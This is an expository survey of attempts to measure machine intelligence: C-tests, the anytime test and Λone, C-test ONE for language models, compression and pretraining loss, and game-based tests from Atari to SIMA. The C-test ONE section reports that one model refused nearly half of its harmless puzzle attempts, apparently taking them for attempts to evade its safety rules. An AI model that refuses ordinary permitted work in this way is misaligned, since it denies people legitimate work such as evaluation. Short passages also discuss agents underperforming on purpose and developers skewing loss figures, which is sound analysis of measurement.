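Insa-Cabrera and colleagues report that people's C-test results correlated highly with their results on a conventional IQ test, but give no figure. This was encouraging for a test whose items came from a formula. But like the evidence behind IQ tests, it validates the test only for people. Hernández-Orallo had planned to give the C-test to machines until Sanghi and Dowe's program suggested that a specialised program could do well on it too.

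The other problem was the amount of computation needed to grade items. Exhaustive search had run trillions of programs to grade a single short item, and it could only handle fairly simple series. A test for superintelligence would need much harder ones.

### The anytime test

Continuing a series requires finding a pattern, but not exploring or planning. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2010), in *Measuring universal intelligence*, therefore replaced the series with interactive environments that give rewards, as Legg and Hutter had done. They wanted a single test for animals, people, present machines and any future machine, however clever or slow.

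They did not want to draw environments using Legg and Hutter's weights, because an environment with a one-bit program would come up in half of all draws and the agent would repeatedly face the same trivial problem. Excluding repeats would not help much, because the tester would then work through the environments roughly from the simplest upwards and might never reach a hard one. The anytime test adapts the difficulty to the agent, so a capable agent soon gets complex environments and a weak one gets simple ones. Some computerised tests for people work similarly.

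The test also takes speed into account, which Legg and Hutter's formula does not. Because a tester may not know whether an unfamiliar agent acts a thousand times a second or once an hour, Hernández-Orallo and Dowe made the test adjust to the agent's speed as well as its ability. They called it an "anytime" test because the tester can stop at any moment and get an approximate score, which becomes more reliable the longer the test runs.

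Rewards range from −1 to 1, and the environments must be balanced, meaning that an agent acting at random should average zero, as it does on AIQ. If all rewards were positive, an agent could get a high total just by taking more steps. The test also excludes environments where an agent's actions can permanently stop affecting its rewards, because the rest of the session would then provide no information about the agent.

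Λone, the first version that people could take, was much simpler than this design. It did not adapt to the examinee or measure speed, so its results are evidence about the environments but not the adaptive procedure.

A Λone environment consists of a few cells joined by arrows, and each action moves the agent along one arrow. The designers avoided a square grid because people and many animals have an inborn sense of direction that would give them an advantage. Two characters, Good and Evil, repeat the same sequence of moves from different starting cells. Good leaves a reward in each cell it visits, while Evil leaves a penalty. To score well, an agent has to work out which character is which, learn the pattern of moves and reach the right cell in time.

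### People against Q-learning

In *Comparing humans and AI agents*, Insa-Cabrera, Dowe and colleagues (2011) gave Λone to 20 people and to Q-learning, a simple learning method that Legg and Veness had also tested. The people were doctoral students and staff from a university department, aged 20 to 50. Each person worked through seven environments of three to nine cells, making 20 to 80 moves in each and 350 in total. Q-learning then took the same 20 tests.

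The designers took some care to make the comparison fair. People saw coloured squares and neutral symbols, with no skull and crossbones to identify Evil, and arrows showed whether a reward was positive or negative.

| | People | Q-learning |
|---|---|---|
| Average reward | 0.237 | 0.259 |
| Standard deviation | 0.150 | 0.122 |
| Correlation between reward and complexity | −0.26 | −0.44 |

Q-learning did slightly better than people, but the difference was not statistically significant. The published statistics are compatible with a true difference from about 0.09 in favour of Q-learning to about 0.05 in favour of people. The experiment therefore rules out the large human advantage that most people would expect, but not a small one. Complexity, which the researchers estimated by compressing Good and Evil's sequence of moves, affected Q-learning more than it affected people.

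A separate experiment without people suggests that the complexity estimate does track difficulty. In *Evaluating a reinforcement learning algorithm with a general intelligence test*, Insa-Cabrera, Dowe and Hernández-Orallo (2011) ran Q-learning for 10,000 moves in each of 300 environments with three, six or nine cells. Q-learning's rewards fell markedly as complexity rose. Rewards hardly changed for three other agents: one that moved at random, one that followed Good whenever it was in an adjacent cell, and one that could see Good's next move in advance. These three agents don't learn, so a more complicated pattern has little effect on their rewards.

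The tie between people and Q-learning has several explanations. One is that the researchers prepared Q-learning unusually thoroughly. They tried 400 combinations of its settings, with 1,000 sessions for each, and chose the best, whereas the people started with only the instructions.

The environments also left out most of what people are good at. Insa-Cabrera and colleagues point out that little of what a person learned in one environment was useful in the next. Good and Evil followed fixed sequences whatever the examinee did, so there was nobody to outwit or cooperate with. The examinee could also see every cell, and there were few enough situations for Q-learning to keep a table of them.

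Q-learning's best settings support this explanation. Its discount factor was 0.35, so it looked only about one and a half moves ahead. If such a short-sighted agent can match university staff, the environments probably require very little planning.

A longer test might not favour people. Insa-Cabrera and colleagues note that Q-learning improves with long practice and that people found some of the patterns in the most complex environments very difficult.

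Another possibility is that the test was right and people really are no better than a simple algorithm at finding arbitrary patterns in unfamiliar environments. Legg and Hutter had wondered in 2007 whether people would score very highly on their measure. Insa-Cabrera and colleagues rejected this possibility because they did not consider Q-learning very intelligent. They were judging the test by an intuition it was supposed to replace, though it is hard to see how anyone could check a new intelligence test without some such intuitions.

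Later evidence supports them. Ruge (2018) compared 85 people with Q-learning on a very small task, with four stimuli and four possible responses, and found that people learned more efficiently. Λone failed to detect any similar advantage.

Insa-Cabrera and colleagues mostly blamed the choice of environments. Weighting by simplicity makes simple patterns common, and they argued that even the complex environments it produces rarely contain rich interaction. They wanted more environments that reward accumulated knowledge and social skill. *On the influence of intelligence in (social) intelligence testing environments* addressed social skill by adding other learning agents that could cooperate or compete with the one being tested. This makes the test more realistic, but an agent's score then depends on which other agents are present.

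### A language model as the reference machine

In October 2026 Hernández-Orallo returned to the C-test with a version for language models, called C-test ONE. The original used a minimal computer with no information about the world as its reference machine, so that the test would not depend on human knowledge. The new version uses a language model instead, because it contains a great deal of human knowledge.

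The "program" is now a hint or rule written in ordinary language. Its length in bits depends on how probable the reference model considers the wording, so a phrase with a probability of 1/1,024 costs 10 bits. The running time is the number $\tau$ of tokens (words or pieces of words) that the model processes while working out the answer. The difficulty of an item is

$$Kt = \min_p \{\, c(p \mid \text{terms shown}) + \log_2 \tau(p) \,\}$$

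where $c$ is the cost of the hint for a model that has already seen the first part of the series. The hint only has to supply what those terms do not reveal.

One item rotates through Michelin stars, basic tastes and days of the week, beginning "1 star, sweet, monday, 2 stars, sour, tuesday". The examinee sees 13 terms, which stop just before the fifth taste, so the next term is "umami". Without a hint, the reference model went back to "sweet", because the series had shown only four tastes. The hint "basic tastes" did not help, but "5 basic tastes" did. That hint adds 31.6 bits to the item's difficulty and the 1,184 tokens the model used add 10.2, for a total of 41.8 bits. Many of the tested models made the same mistake, and only 14 of their 36 attempts were correct.

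Items go through four stages before anyone takes the test:

1. A medium-sized model, Gemini 3.6 Flash, writes a rule that combines pieces of knowledge with operations such as reversing or interleaving.
2. The same model follows the rule several times, to check that it always produces the same series.
3. The model proposes rival rules, and the program shows more terms until no rival of similar cost remains.
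4. A small reference model continues the series with the help of a hint or the full rule, which certifies the item and gives its difficulty.

A weak model can set questions for a stronger one in this way because it starts with the rule and only has to follow it, while the stronger model sees only the series and has to discover the rule, which is much harder. The method also avoids the exhaustive search that limited the original C-test, since a language model proposes likely hints and the small model tries a few of them.

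Of 151 generated series, 107 passed the second stage and 71 the third. The main reference model, Qwen3-14B, certified 51. Hernández-Orallo gave the items to 12 language models, which had to supply the next five terms without error. The table shows five of the models.

| Model | Solves over two-thirds below | Solves under one-third above | Correct on the 71 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 129 bits | 190 bits | 59% |
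| Claude Opus 5 | 119 bits | 182 bits | 57% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 116 bits | 171 bits | 57% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 69 bits | 105 bits | 32% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 8 bits | 11 bits | 9% |

The two middle columns come from curves fitted to the 51 certified items. Success fell as difficulty rose, with a rank correlation of −0.79 across all the models. The formula therefore predicts fairly well which items models will fail, even though it uses no data about who has failed them before. For the ten models that also appear in Epoch AI's general index of AI capability, the two rankings had a correlation of 0.76.

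The choice of reference machine still matters for single items. One series, built from reversed names of months, has a difficulty of 50 bits with Qwen3-14B, 114 with the smaller Qwen3-8B and 128 with Phi-4-reasoning. But the 12 examinees rank in almost the same order with all three reference models, with correlations of 0.92 or higher. Legg and Veness lacked this kind of evidence when they tested AIQ on versions of a single language. However, three language models trained on similar text are not very different machines either.

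### The items that nobody solves

Hernández-Orallo calls the difficulty range where a model solves fewer than a third of the items its "supra-intelligence window". For GPT-5.6 Sol, it runs from 190 bits to 380, the difficulty of the hardest certified item. GPT-5.6 Sol solved two of the items in this range on most of its attempts, but the range contains only ten items, so its true success rate there could be anywhere from 3% to 56%.

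One of the hardest items, at 303 bits, starts "red 1, yellow 9, green 21, brown 71". The colours are snooker balls in order of value. The rule for each number is to multiply the ball's position by its value, square the product, add up the digits of the result, add the position, reverse the digits, and halve the reversed number if it is even. For brown, the steps give 16 (4 × 4), 256, 13, 17 and 71. None of the 12 models solved it on any attempt, although most continued the colours correctly.

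Failing an item like this is weak evidence that someone or something lacks intelligence. After the model has seen 60 terms, stating the rule still takes 290 bits, only 12 fewer than before it saw any. Almost nothing about how the numbers were made can be learned from them, so solving the item is close to guessing a code. A system that regularly solved such items would be extraordinarily good at finding hidden rules, but a superintelligent system might also fail many of them.

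The difficulties are also only upper limits, because the procedure tries a small selection of hints. For the series of months, it never tried two hints that take fewer bits than the successful one and mean almost the same. The running time, which distinguishes Levin's measure from Kolmogorov's, made little difference. Even a million tokens would add only 20 bits, and leaving the running time out changes the overall correlation by 0.01.

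The scores of some Claude models should be read with particular caution. Claude Fable 5.1 refused 100 of its 213 attempts, possibly because cryptic series look like attempts to get round its safety rules. Hernández-Orallo therefore used a setting that passes refused questions to another model, which supplied roughly two-fifths of the answers recorded for Fable. Fable got 86% right on the questions it answered itself, but this figure overstates its ability because it had refused many of the hardest ones.

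C-test ONE covers only series, which are written in English and drawn mostly from Western culture. Hernández-Orallo suggests small games as a next step and argues that the same checks could expose weaknesses in existing tests such as the ARC puzzles. SuperARC, for example, does not check for rival continuations, so a model may lose marks for a reasonable answer.

C-test ONE can show that one model is 50 bits ahead of another, but no people took the test, so it can't show which models score above humans. That comparison would require giving people the same items.

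## Text compression as a measure

Someone has to create every series in the C-test and check that it has one clear answer. Ordinary text supplies an enormous number of similar questions, because a program can try to predict each character from the ones before it. A tester can therefore measure how well a program predicts a book or an encyclopedia, and use the result to calculate how small a file the program could compress the text into.

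### Why prediction and compression are the same task

A good compressor uses few bits for likely symbols and many for unlikely ones. If a predictor gives the next symbol probability $p$, the ideal code for that symbol is $-\log_2 p$ bits long. C-test ONE uses the same rule to set the penalty for a hint. Claude Shannon proved in 1948 that no lossless code can use fewer bits on average when the probabilities are correct.

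Suppose a predictor reads the word "quit" one letter at a time and gives each correct letter the probability shown here.

| Letter | Probability | Cost in bits |
|---|---|---|
| q | 1/128 | 7.00 |
| u | 0.97 | 0.04 |
| i | 1/2 | 1.00 |
| t | 1/4 | 2.00 |
| Total | | 10.04 |

The average is 2.5 bits per character. A program that had no information about English and gave the 26 letters and the space equal probability would need 4.75 bits per character, or 19 bits for the word.

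Arithmetic coding can use a fraction of a bit for a letter because it encodes the whole text as a single number. It starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and, at each letter, narrows it to that letter's share, which is proportional to the letter's predicted probability. After "quit" the remaining interval is about 1/1,056 wide, so 11 or 12 bits are enough to specify a number inside it. The length is rounded up to a whole number of bits only once per text, which hardly matters in a long file. To recover the text, the decompressor runs the same predictor and, at each step, picks the letter whose share contains the number.

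A compressor can also serve as a predictor. If adding "e" to a text makes the compressed file 1 bit longer and adding "x" makes it 9 bits longer, the compressor in effect treats "e" as 256 times more likely.

### Mahoney's proposal and the Hutter Prize

In 1999 the computer scientist Matt Mahoney proposed replacing the Turing test with text compression. Mahoney imagined a program that knew the true probability of every possible piece of human dialogue. Given a judge's question $Q$, it could calculate the probability of any answer $A$ as

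$$P(A \mid Q) = \frac{P(QA)}{P(Q)}$$

and give each answer as often as people do, so the judge could not tell it from a person. Legg and Hutter made the same connection in 2007, using the example of a compressor tested on a very large collection of dialogue.

Compression avoids two of the Turing test's problems. It gives a number rather than a pass or fail, so a developer can detect a 1% improvement. It also needs no judge, since anyone can decompress the file, check that it matches the original and count the bits. But Mahoney's argument concerns a perfect predictor, and it does not show how convincing a program would be if it used 10% more bits than the ideal. The patterns such a program missed could be the ones a judge would notice.

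In 1951 Shannon estimated how well people predict English by asking them to guess a text letter by letter and counting their guesses. He put the result between 0.6 and 1.3 bits per character. In 2007 Legg and Hutter cited figures of about 1.5 bits for the best programs and about 1 for people. At those rates, a text of a million characters would take up about 188,000 bytes with the best program and 125,000 with a predictor as good as a person.

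Hutter had set up a prize the year before, offering 50,000 euros for improvements in compressing the first 100 million bytes of a copy of the English Wikipedia. Entries had to reproduce the file exactly, and their size included the decompression program. Without that rule, an entrant could have hidden the whole file in the decompressor and submitted an empty archive. An entry's total size is therefore an upper limit on the file's Kolmogorov complexity.

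The size to beat in 2006 was about 18.3 million bytes, or 1.47 bits per character if each byte counts as one character. By 2017 Alexander Rhatushnyak had reduced it to 15.3 million bytes, or 1.22 bits per character. In 2020 Hutter increased the fund to 500,000 euros and the corpus to a billion bytes. Each 1% improvement now earns 5,000 euros, and the program must finish in about 50 hours on one processor core with less than 10 GB of memory. The record on the larger file was about 0.93 bits per character at the time. In September 2024 Kaido Orav and Byron Knoll reduced it to 110.8 million bytes, or 0.89 bits per character.

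That is below the 1 bit that Legg and Hutter cited for people, but the two numbers are not comparable. The Wikipedia file contains a lot of repetitive markup, such as tags and links, which is easier to predict than prose.

### Why a good compressor might not be intelligent

Legg and Hutter objected that a system could compress text well and still act badly. A compressor only has to predict what somebody else has written. Predicting well and acting well can even conflict. For example, a system that compresses students' exam answers well has to predict their common mistakes, which it would need to avoid if it took the exam itself.

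They also objected that predicting an encyclopedia tests an adult's knowledge. A child who learns quickly would do poorly, and a program with a large store of facts would do well even if it learned slowly. The Hutter Prize partly deals with this by including the decompressor in the total size, so every fact an entrant builds in makes the entry larger. The same rule makes the prize a poor guide to recent progress, because a language model with a billion parameters (the numbers set in training), stored at one byte each, would take up as much space as the whole corpus.

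### Language models as compressors

Developers of language models now train them on almost the same quantity. In pretraining, the first and longest stage, a model reads a huge amount of text and adjusts its parameters to predict each token. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation. One takes the probability the model gave to each correct token, takes the negative natural logarithm, and averages the results:

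$$L = -\frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln p_i$$

This average is the pretraining loss, also called log-perplexity, and lower is better. Dividing it by 0.693 gives bits per token, and dividing that by the average number of characters per token gives bits per character.

In *Language modeling is compression* (2023), Delétang and colleagues, including Hutter and Veness, tested language models as compressors. They reported that Chinchilla 70B, a model trained mainly on text, reduced image patches to 43% of their original size and speech recordings to 16%. PNG, a format designed for images, reduced the patches to 59%, and FLAC, a format designed for sound, reduced the recordings to 30%. This suggests that the model had learned something general about finding patterns by training on text.

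Those percentages leave out the size of the model itself. At two bytes per parameter, Chinchilla takes up 140 GB, so using it to compress a 1 GB file would save no space. When Delétang and colleagues counted the parameters, compression got worse once models exceeded a certain size. However, a sender can transmit the training program instead of the parameters, then encode each piece of text with the model before training on that piece. The receiver decodes the piece, trains an identical model on it and continues. The total length of the transmission is then a short program plus the model's losses during training. Unlike the loss of a finished model, this total is larger when the model learns slowly.

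*Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (2024), by Huang and colleagues, compared how well about 30 public models compressed recent text, measured in bits per character, with their average scores on 12 benchmarks. The relationship was close to a straight line, with a correlation of about −0.95 in each of general knowledge, coding and mathematics. This is good evidence that compression tracked ability among pretrained models of that period. However, larger models trained on more data tend to do better at both compression and benchmarks, so a high correlation was likely in any case.

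By then machines had already passed people on this measure. In 2022 Buck Shlegeris and colleagues found that people were worse than even a small version of the language model GPT-3 at predicting the next token of ordinary web text. Few would have called that model more intelligent than a person, so matching people at text prediction is a poor marker of human-level intelligence.

### OpenAI's record of pretraining loss

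In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that AI developers use loss to compare their models and agree on safety limits. The November 22 post included OpenAI's own figures for 13 models since GPT-3.5, measured on part of the company's code that it had kept out of training. According to a Taiwanese news report, 自由時報's *OpenAI公開內部模型數據0.732 首席科學家示警AI最快2027年加速自我研發* (2026), an unreleased model had reached a loss of 0.732, or about 1.06 bits per token, which is roughly the uncertainty of choosing between two equally likely options.

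Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed the figures for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. They fitted two straight lines that meet in February 2026. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year before that date and 0.156 a year after it, 7.1 times as fast. This means the typical (geometric mean) probability a model gave to the correct token grew by about 2% a year at first and then by about 17%. Standard scaling laws would instead suggest a slowdown, because each further reduction in loss takes more computing than the last.

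The second line covers less than a year, so its slope is uncertain. A Swedish news report, Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), says METR now puts the factor between four and ten, depending on how one fits the trend.

gw (2026), a pseudonymous user of the forum LessWrong, offers a less dramatic explanation than a general acceleration in AI. In *gw's Shortform*, gw argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then caught up. The new models would have combined two years of accumulated research with computing power that OpenAI had not yet used. Anthropic's loss curve, published on December 4, gives this some support. Techkoll reports METR's view that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly, partly because it had kept falling while OpenAI's was fairly flat. If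 catching up explains most of the change at OpenAI, OpenAI's loss should not keep falling this fast.

Broader measures of ability did not speed up at the same time. METR and the research group Epoch AI each combine many benchmark results into an index, and neither shows a break in early 2026. METR's researchers suggest, as a possible explanation, that models also differ in how well they use a longer answer. A model that reasons productively for thousands of tokens can score higher on benchmarks without any change in its pretraining loss.

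### Comparing scores between texts and models

Loss depends heavily on the text. The AI company Magic tested several openly available models in bits per byte, which for plain English is nearly the same as bits per character. Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) includes these results for models by DeepSeek and Nvidia:

| Text | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Nemotron 3 Ultra |
|---|---|---|
| Private code | 0.202 | 0.203 |
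| Research papers | 0.404 | 0.406 |
| Reasoning on maths problems | 0.678 | 0.619 |

DeepSeek's model is very slightly ahead on code and papers but well behind on mathematics. If a tester used only one of these texts, the choice could change which system ranks first, just as the choice of reference machine can for universal intelligence.

Loss on a fixed text also depends on the training data, since a model has an advantage if its training data resembles that text. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models on text collections from different years. To avoid this problem, they compared the models by benchmark scores, although these were noisier than loss. Critics raised a similar problem with OpenAI's graph, because newer models train on more code and OpenAI measured their loss on code. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models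 improve*, found that this might not matter much, since loss on code, on web text and on a mixture of other material correlated strongly among 19 open models.

Loss per token is also hard to compare between models that split text differently. If one model splits a text into 25 tokens and another into 20, and both compress it to 25 bits, the first averages 1 bit per token and the second 1.25. The second looks worse although the compressed files are the same size. *The weighted perplexity benchmark* corrects for this by dividing each model's total loss on the text by the same number of tokens. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, mentions a concern that OpenAI may not have corrected for its change of tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If it didn't, and the newer tokens are longer, the graph understates the progress between those two models.

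### What later training adds

Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI's pretraining loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart. During that time OpenAI's models became far better at mathematics and programming. Most of the improvement came from later training, especially reinforcement learning, and from letting models reason before they answer, so pretraining loss did not reflect it.

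Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, makes the same objection on behalf of Anthropic but calls loss "an excellent research tool". A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026), gives Kaplan's figures. GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, but GPT-4o scored 127 on a general capability scale and o1 scored 142.5. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137, compared with 149 for o3.

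Ivanov estimated the size of this effect in open models released between January 2025 and July 2026 by fitting a formula that predicts a model's score on Epoch's index from its pretraining loss and release date. Scores rose by 6.9 points a year among models with the same loss, compared with 13.3 points a year for the best open models overall. Roughly half of the progress was therefore not reflected in the loss, with a margin of error from 35% to 75%. Ivanov cautions that the figure may not apply to the leading companies' closed models.

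Loss also becomes less reliable if developers have a reason to keep it high, as they would under the limits Pachocki proposed. Ivanov gives the extreme example of a model that never outputs the letter Z. Its loss on ordinary text is infinite, but it could be as capable as any other model. Kaplan worries about subtler versions, in which a company changes its training to make the loss look worse without weakening the model.

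Even an accurate loss figure is hard to translate into ability. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y* compares loss to human reaction time, which is related to intelligence but not linearly. A small drop in loss can accompany a large gain in ability. For example, a model that cannot correct mistakes and has a 99% chance of getting each step right will complete a 100-step task 37% of the time. If the chance per step rises to 99.9%, it succeeds 90% of the time, yet its average loss on those steps falls by only 0.009.

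Small differences like this are hardest to interpret near the bottom of the scale. Every text has a minimum loss above zero, because writers choose words and programmers choose variable names that no reader could predict with certainty. Nobody knows that minimum for OpenAI's code, so nobody can tell how much of the 0.732 a better model could remove. A model that reached the minimum would predict OpenAI's code as well as possible, but it would not necessarily be superintelligent. It might still be unable to finish a long project of its own, which benchmarks of paid work test.

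## Whether games can measure general intelligence

Games come closer than text compression to what Legg and Hutter meant by achieving goals, because a player has to act and each move changes the situation it faces next. Games also have scores, and people have already invented thousands of games.

### Legg's milestone

The 2011 interviewer also asked Legg for a milestone after which human-level machine intelligence would probably follow within five years. Legg called the question difficult but said "we'll be getting close" when a machine can learn to play a very wide range of games from a stream of perceptual input and output, and can transfer understanding across games.

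This answer sets three separate conditions:

- The machine learns a really wide range of games.
- It learns through something like a screen and a joystick, so nobody has to translate each game into a convenient description first.
- What it learns in one game helps it with others.

Legg did not say how many games would be enough, how well the machine had to play them or how much practice it could have. People can therefore disagree about whether a given system has reached the milestone.

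### The case for games

*Measuring Intelligence through Games* (Schaul, Togelius and Schmidhuber, 2011) made a detailed case for using games to test general intelligence. A game's score is a natural reward, and it often rises in small steps, so it can separate two weak players as well as two strong ones. Designers make most games for people to learn while playing, so the difficulty increases gradually over a wide range. Games also run fast on a computer, and one research version of *Super Mario Bros.* could run a couple of hundred games a second. Games are so diverse that there is arguably one related to almost every human cognitive task.

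The idea of using games to measure performance beyond the human level was older. Hassan Masum and colleagues proposed in *The Turing Ratio* (2003) that testers compare people and programs on scales that continue past human performance. One of their examples was a rating derived from pairwise comparisons, like the Elo ratings of chess players. If one player's rating is $d$ points higher than another's, the expected score of the stronger player is

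$$P = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-d/400}}$$

In the Elo system, a lead of 200 points means an expected score of 76%, and a lead of 400 points means 91%. The scale has no top, so it can still rank programs that are far better than every person, which the Turing test and IQ could not do. But an Elo rating covers one game and depends on who else has played, so Masum and colleagues also discussed the breadth of tasks a system can do.

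### Schaul, Togelius and Schmidhuber's test

Schaul and colleagues wanted a practical version of universal intelligence, limited to games. A tester would carry it out as follows:

1. Choose a game description language, in which a short text states the rules of a game and a program called an interpreter turns the text into something playable.
2. Calculate each game's complexity from the length of its description and the time it takes to run.
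3. Draw games at random, with simpler ones more likely to come up.
4. Give the agent a fixed amount of time for each game, beginning with a learning phase in which its score does not count.
5. Let the agent decide when to begin the scored phase. The game resets at that point, and the agent cannot go back.
6. Record the agent's average score over the rounds it completes in the scored phase. An agent that never begins this phase gets zero.
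7. Average the results over all the games drawn.

As in the C-test, the complexity in step 2 is a length in bits plus the logarithm of a running time, here the expected time for one round. The tester uses the description as written, so nobody has to search for the shortest one. Suppose two games have 200-bit descriptions, but one needs a thousand computing steps per round and the other a million. Their complexities are about 210 and 220, so the faster game comes up about a thousand times as often.

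If a game includes a fixed opponent, the opponent's program counts as part of the game's description, so a game against a stronger program usually has less weight. This rule is consistent, but it makes high levels of ability hard to measure, because an opponent whose program takes a million bits would in practice never come up. For games between agents, Schaul and colleagues suggested a separate relative ranking, such as Elo.

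The learning phase deals with a problem that the universal intelligence formula leaves to the agent. If every round counts, an agent loses points by exploring. If the tester instead measures improvement across rounds, an agent can get a high score by playing badly on purpose at first. With an unscored phase, an agent can explore freely and gains nothing by hiding its skill. The phase also suits different kinds of agent, since a program that reasons from the start can begin the scored phase at once, while one that evolves its strategy can first play thousands of quick practice rounds.

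Taking the average in step 6 keeps agents from scoring well just by acting fast. Suppose a careful player takes six minutes per round and wins 90% of the time, while a random player takes a tenth of a second and wins 1% of the time. In an hour, the careful player wins nine rounds and the random player wins about 360. Total wins and wins per minute would both favour the random player, but the average per round favours the careful player, at 0.9 to 0.01.

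Averaging leaves a smaller loophole, because the agent controls how many rounds it finishes. An agent that wins half its rounds could stop after its first win by thinking until its time ran out. With enough time, its expected average would be about 0.69 instead of 0.5. The tester could prevent this by fixing the number of scored rounds.

### Deep Blue and the chess debate

Deep Blue's win over Kasparov in May 1997 was the most famous game result and also the best-known argument against using games to measure general intelligence. Deep Blue won the match by 3½ points to 2½, searching around 200 million positions a second. Researchers had argued for years that serious progress in a game as complex as chess would produce techniques useful for real problems, but Schaul and colleagues concluded that it had not.

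McCarthy had hoped that chess would do for AI what the fruit fly did for genetics. He complained that the field had developed as genetics might have if geneticists had spent their time breeding fruit flies for racing, which would have produced some science but mainly very fast flies.

After the match, nearly all commentators concluded that chess did not require intelligence. Schaul and colleagues complained that people were moving the goalposts again, but the commentators also had a point, because Deep Blue showed that a program can play chess better than anyone without any other ability. Before 1997 people could reasonably doubt this, since every strong chess player they knew of was a person with many other abilities.

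Deep Blue's designers supplied much of its skill by working with grandmasters on its opening moves and on the function that evaluated positions. François Chollet later argued more generally that enough built-in knowledge or practice can produce skill at any fixed task. Drawing new games at random partly answers this objection, since designers cannot prepare for a game they have never seen. They can still prepare for the kind of game that the language used to describe the games tends to produce. For example, a program that looks several moves ahead is useful in almost any two-player board game.

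### What a description language leaves out

Critics might also say that most games drawn at random will be meaningless. Schaul and colleagues replied that such games do little harm, because every agent fails the impossible ones and every minimally intelligent agent masters the trivial ones, so only the interesting games affect the ranking. They are right about the ranking, but the meaningless games still take time to run. If only one game in 100 separates the agents, a tester has to run 10,000 games to get 100 useful ones. They suggested checking automatically whether a game is playable before using it, which would help.

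Bias in the language is a more serious problem, and they conceded that this objection had "some substance". Stanford's language, used in a contest for general game-playing programs, takes two pages to describe Tic-Tac-Toe, while Ludi, a language for board games, needs six lines. A third language they cited can describe only games similar to *Pac-Man*. Games with shorter descriptions are more likely to come up in the test, so whoever designs the language also decides which games dominate. Hibbard had found the same problem with reference machines.

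A more powerful language does not remove the bias. *The Ludii Game Description Language is Universal* (Soemers, Piette and colleagues, 2022) proves that the language of Ludii, another system for general games, can express any finite game, including games with chance and hidden information. The proof turns every possible position into a point on a board and has the players move markers from point to point, but the resulting descriptions are enormous. Tic-Tac-Toe takes about a dozen lines of text with Ludii's ordinary vocabulary of boards, pieces and lines. The method in the proof would need a board with about 1.6 million points, because each of the 549,946 possible sequences of moves, counting unfinished games, needs three points, one for each player and one for the true state of play. A test that favours short descriptions would almost never include a game that Ludii can describe only in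 this way.

Games also omit much of life, because they have fixed rules and an agreed score and usually end within hours. Somebody running a company or raising a child has to work out what counts as success and may wait years to learn whether they have achieved it. Schaul and colleagues answered a related objection, that their test ignored bodies and senses, by suggesting that the interpreter could contain a complete 3D game engine, which would make the games richer but still leave them with an agreed score.

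### From logic rules to Atari screens

The Stanford contest, which began in 2005, was an early test of the condition about range. Each program received the rules of an unfamiliar game in a logical language, had a short time to study them, and then played. CadiaPlayer, from Reykjavik University, won in 2007 and 2008 by simulating huge numbers of complete games and favouring the moves that tended to win. The contest kept designers from preparing for particular games, but it involved no perception and little learning. Schaul and colleagues noted that giving the agents a complete description of each game favoured reasoning over learning, and that few teams took part.

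The Arcade Learning Environment, which Marc Bellemare, Joel Veness and colleagues published in 2013, added perception. It lets an agent play games for the Atari 2600, a home console from 1977. The agent receives the 160-by-210-pixel screen and chooses among 18 joystick actions. Bellemare and colleagues adjusted their own agents' settings on five games and then tested the agents on 50 others, so they could not tailor the settings to the test games.

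DeepMind's agent DQN, a form of Q-learning with a neural network, followed in 2015. Legg and Veness were among its 19 authors. They used the same network design and settings on 49 games and scored each result on a scale where random play is 0 and a professional games tester is 100:

$$\text{score} = 100 \times \frac{\text{agent} - \text{random}}{\text{human} - \text{random}}$$

The table compares DQN with four later systems.

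| System | Year | Games | Result | Game time per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 2015 | 49 | Over 75 on 29 games | 38 days |
| Agent57 | 2020 | 57 | Over 100 on every game | Up to about 42 years |
| EfficientZero | 2021 | 26 | Median of 109 | 2 hours |
| MEME | 2022 | 57 | Over 100 on every game | About 75 days |
| Gato | 2022 | 51 | At least 100 on 23 games | Learned from recordings |

The human tester had about two hours of practice on each game. Agent57 is best known for beating the human score on every game, but it needed far more experience to do so. Its slowest game took nearly 80 billion frames, or roughly 40 years of play at 60 frames a second. Some games were hard partly because they rarely give rewards. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, a player has to climb ladders and avoid a skull before earning any points, and DQN, which explored by pressing buttons at random, scored nothing.

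EfficientZero's results largely resolved the complaint about practice, but they covered fewer and generally easier games. A score of 100 is also a modest standard, since human record holders have scored far higher than the tester in many of these games.

### The evidence on transfer

None of the first four systems in the table meets the condition about transfer. The researchers trained a new network from scratch for each game, so an agent that had mastered 56 games had no advantage in the 57th. Only the learning method, which people had designed, carried over.

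Even small changes to a game could make such agents play badly. In 2017, researchers at the company Vicarious moved the paddle in *Breakout* slightly higher, and the score of an agent trained on the ordinary version collapsed. A person who has learned *Breakout* would hardly notice the difference. The agent had apparently learned which actions worked with particular arrangements of pixels without learning anything like the idea of hitting a ball.

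DeepMind's Gato was a single network that used the same weights for 604 tasks, including playing Atari games, captioning pictures, chatting and stacking blocks with a robot arm. Some observers thought it matched the "proto-AGI" that Legg had forecast in 2011. Gato learned mostly by imitating recordings of specialised agents, so the games it played were ones that other systems had already learned. When its developers tested transfer on *Boxing*, an Atari game they had held back, earlier training on the other tasks did not help Gato learn it. They suspected that the game looked too different from the rest of the data.

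Other results were more encouraging. In 2022, Google researchers trained a network on recordings of 41 Atari games. Given a small amount of data from five other games, it learned them better than a network with no earlier training. In 2024, DeepMind tested SIMA, an agent that follows instructions in everyday language in 3D video games, using only the screen, a keyboard and a mouse. An agent trained on all the games but one did nearly as well on the missing game, on average, as an agent trained only on that game. Although the tasks were mostly short, such as climbing a ladder or opening a map, SIMA is the closest of these systems to Legg's idea because it combined perception with clear transfer.

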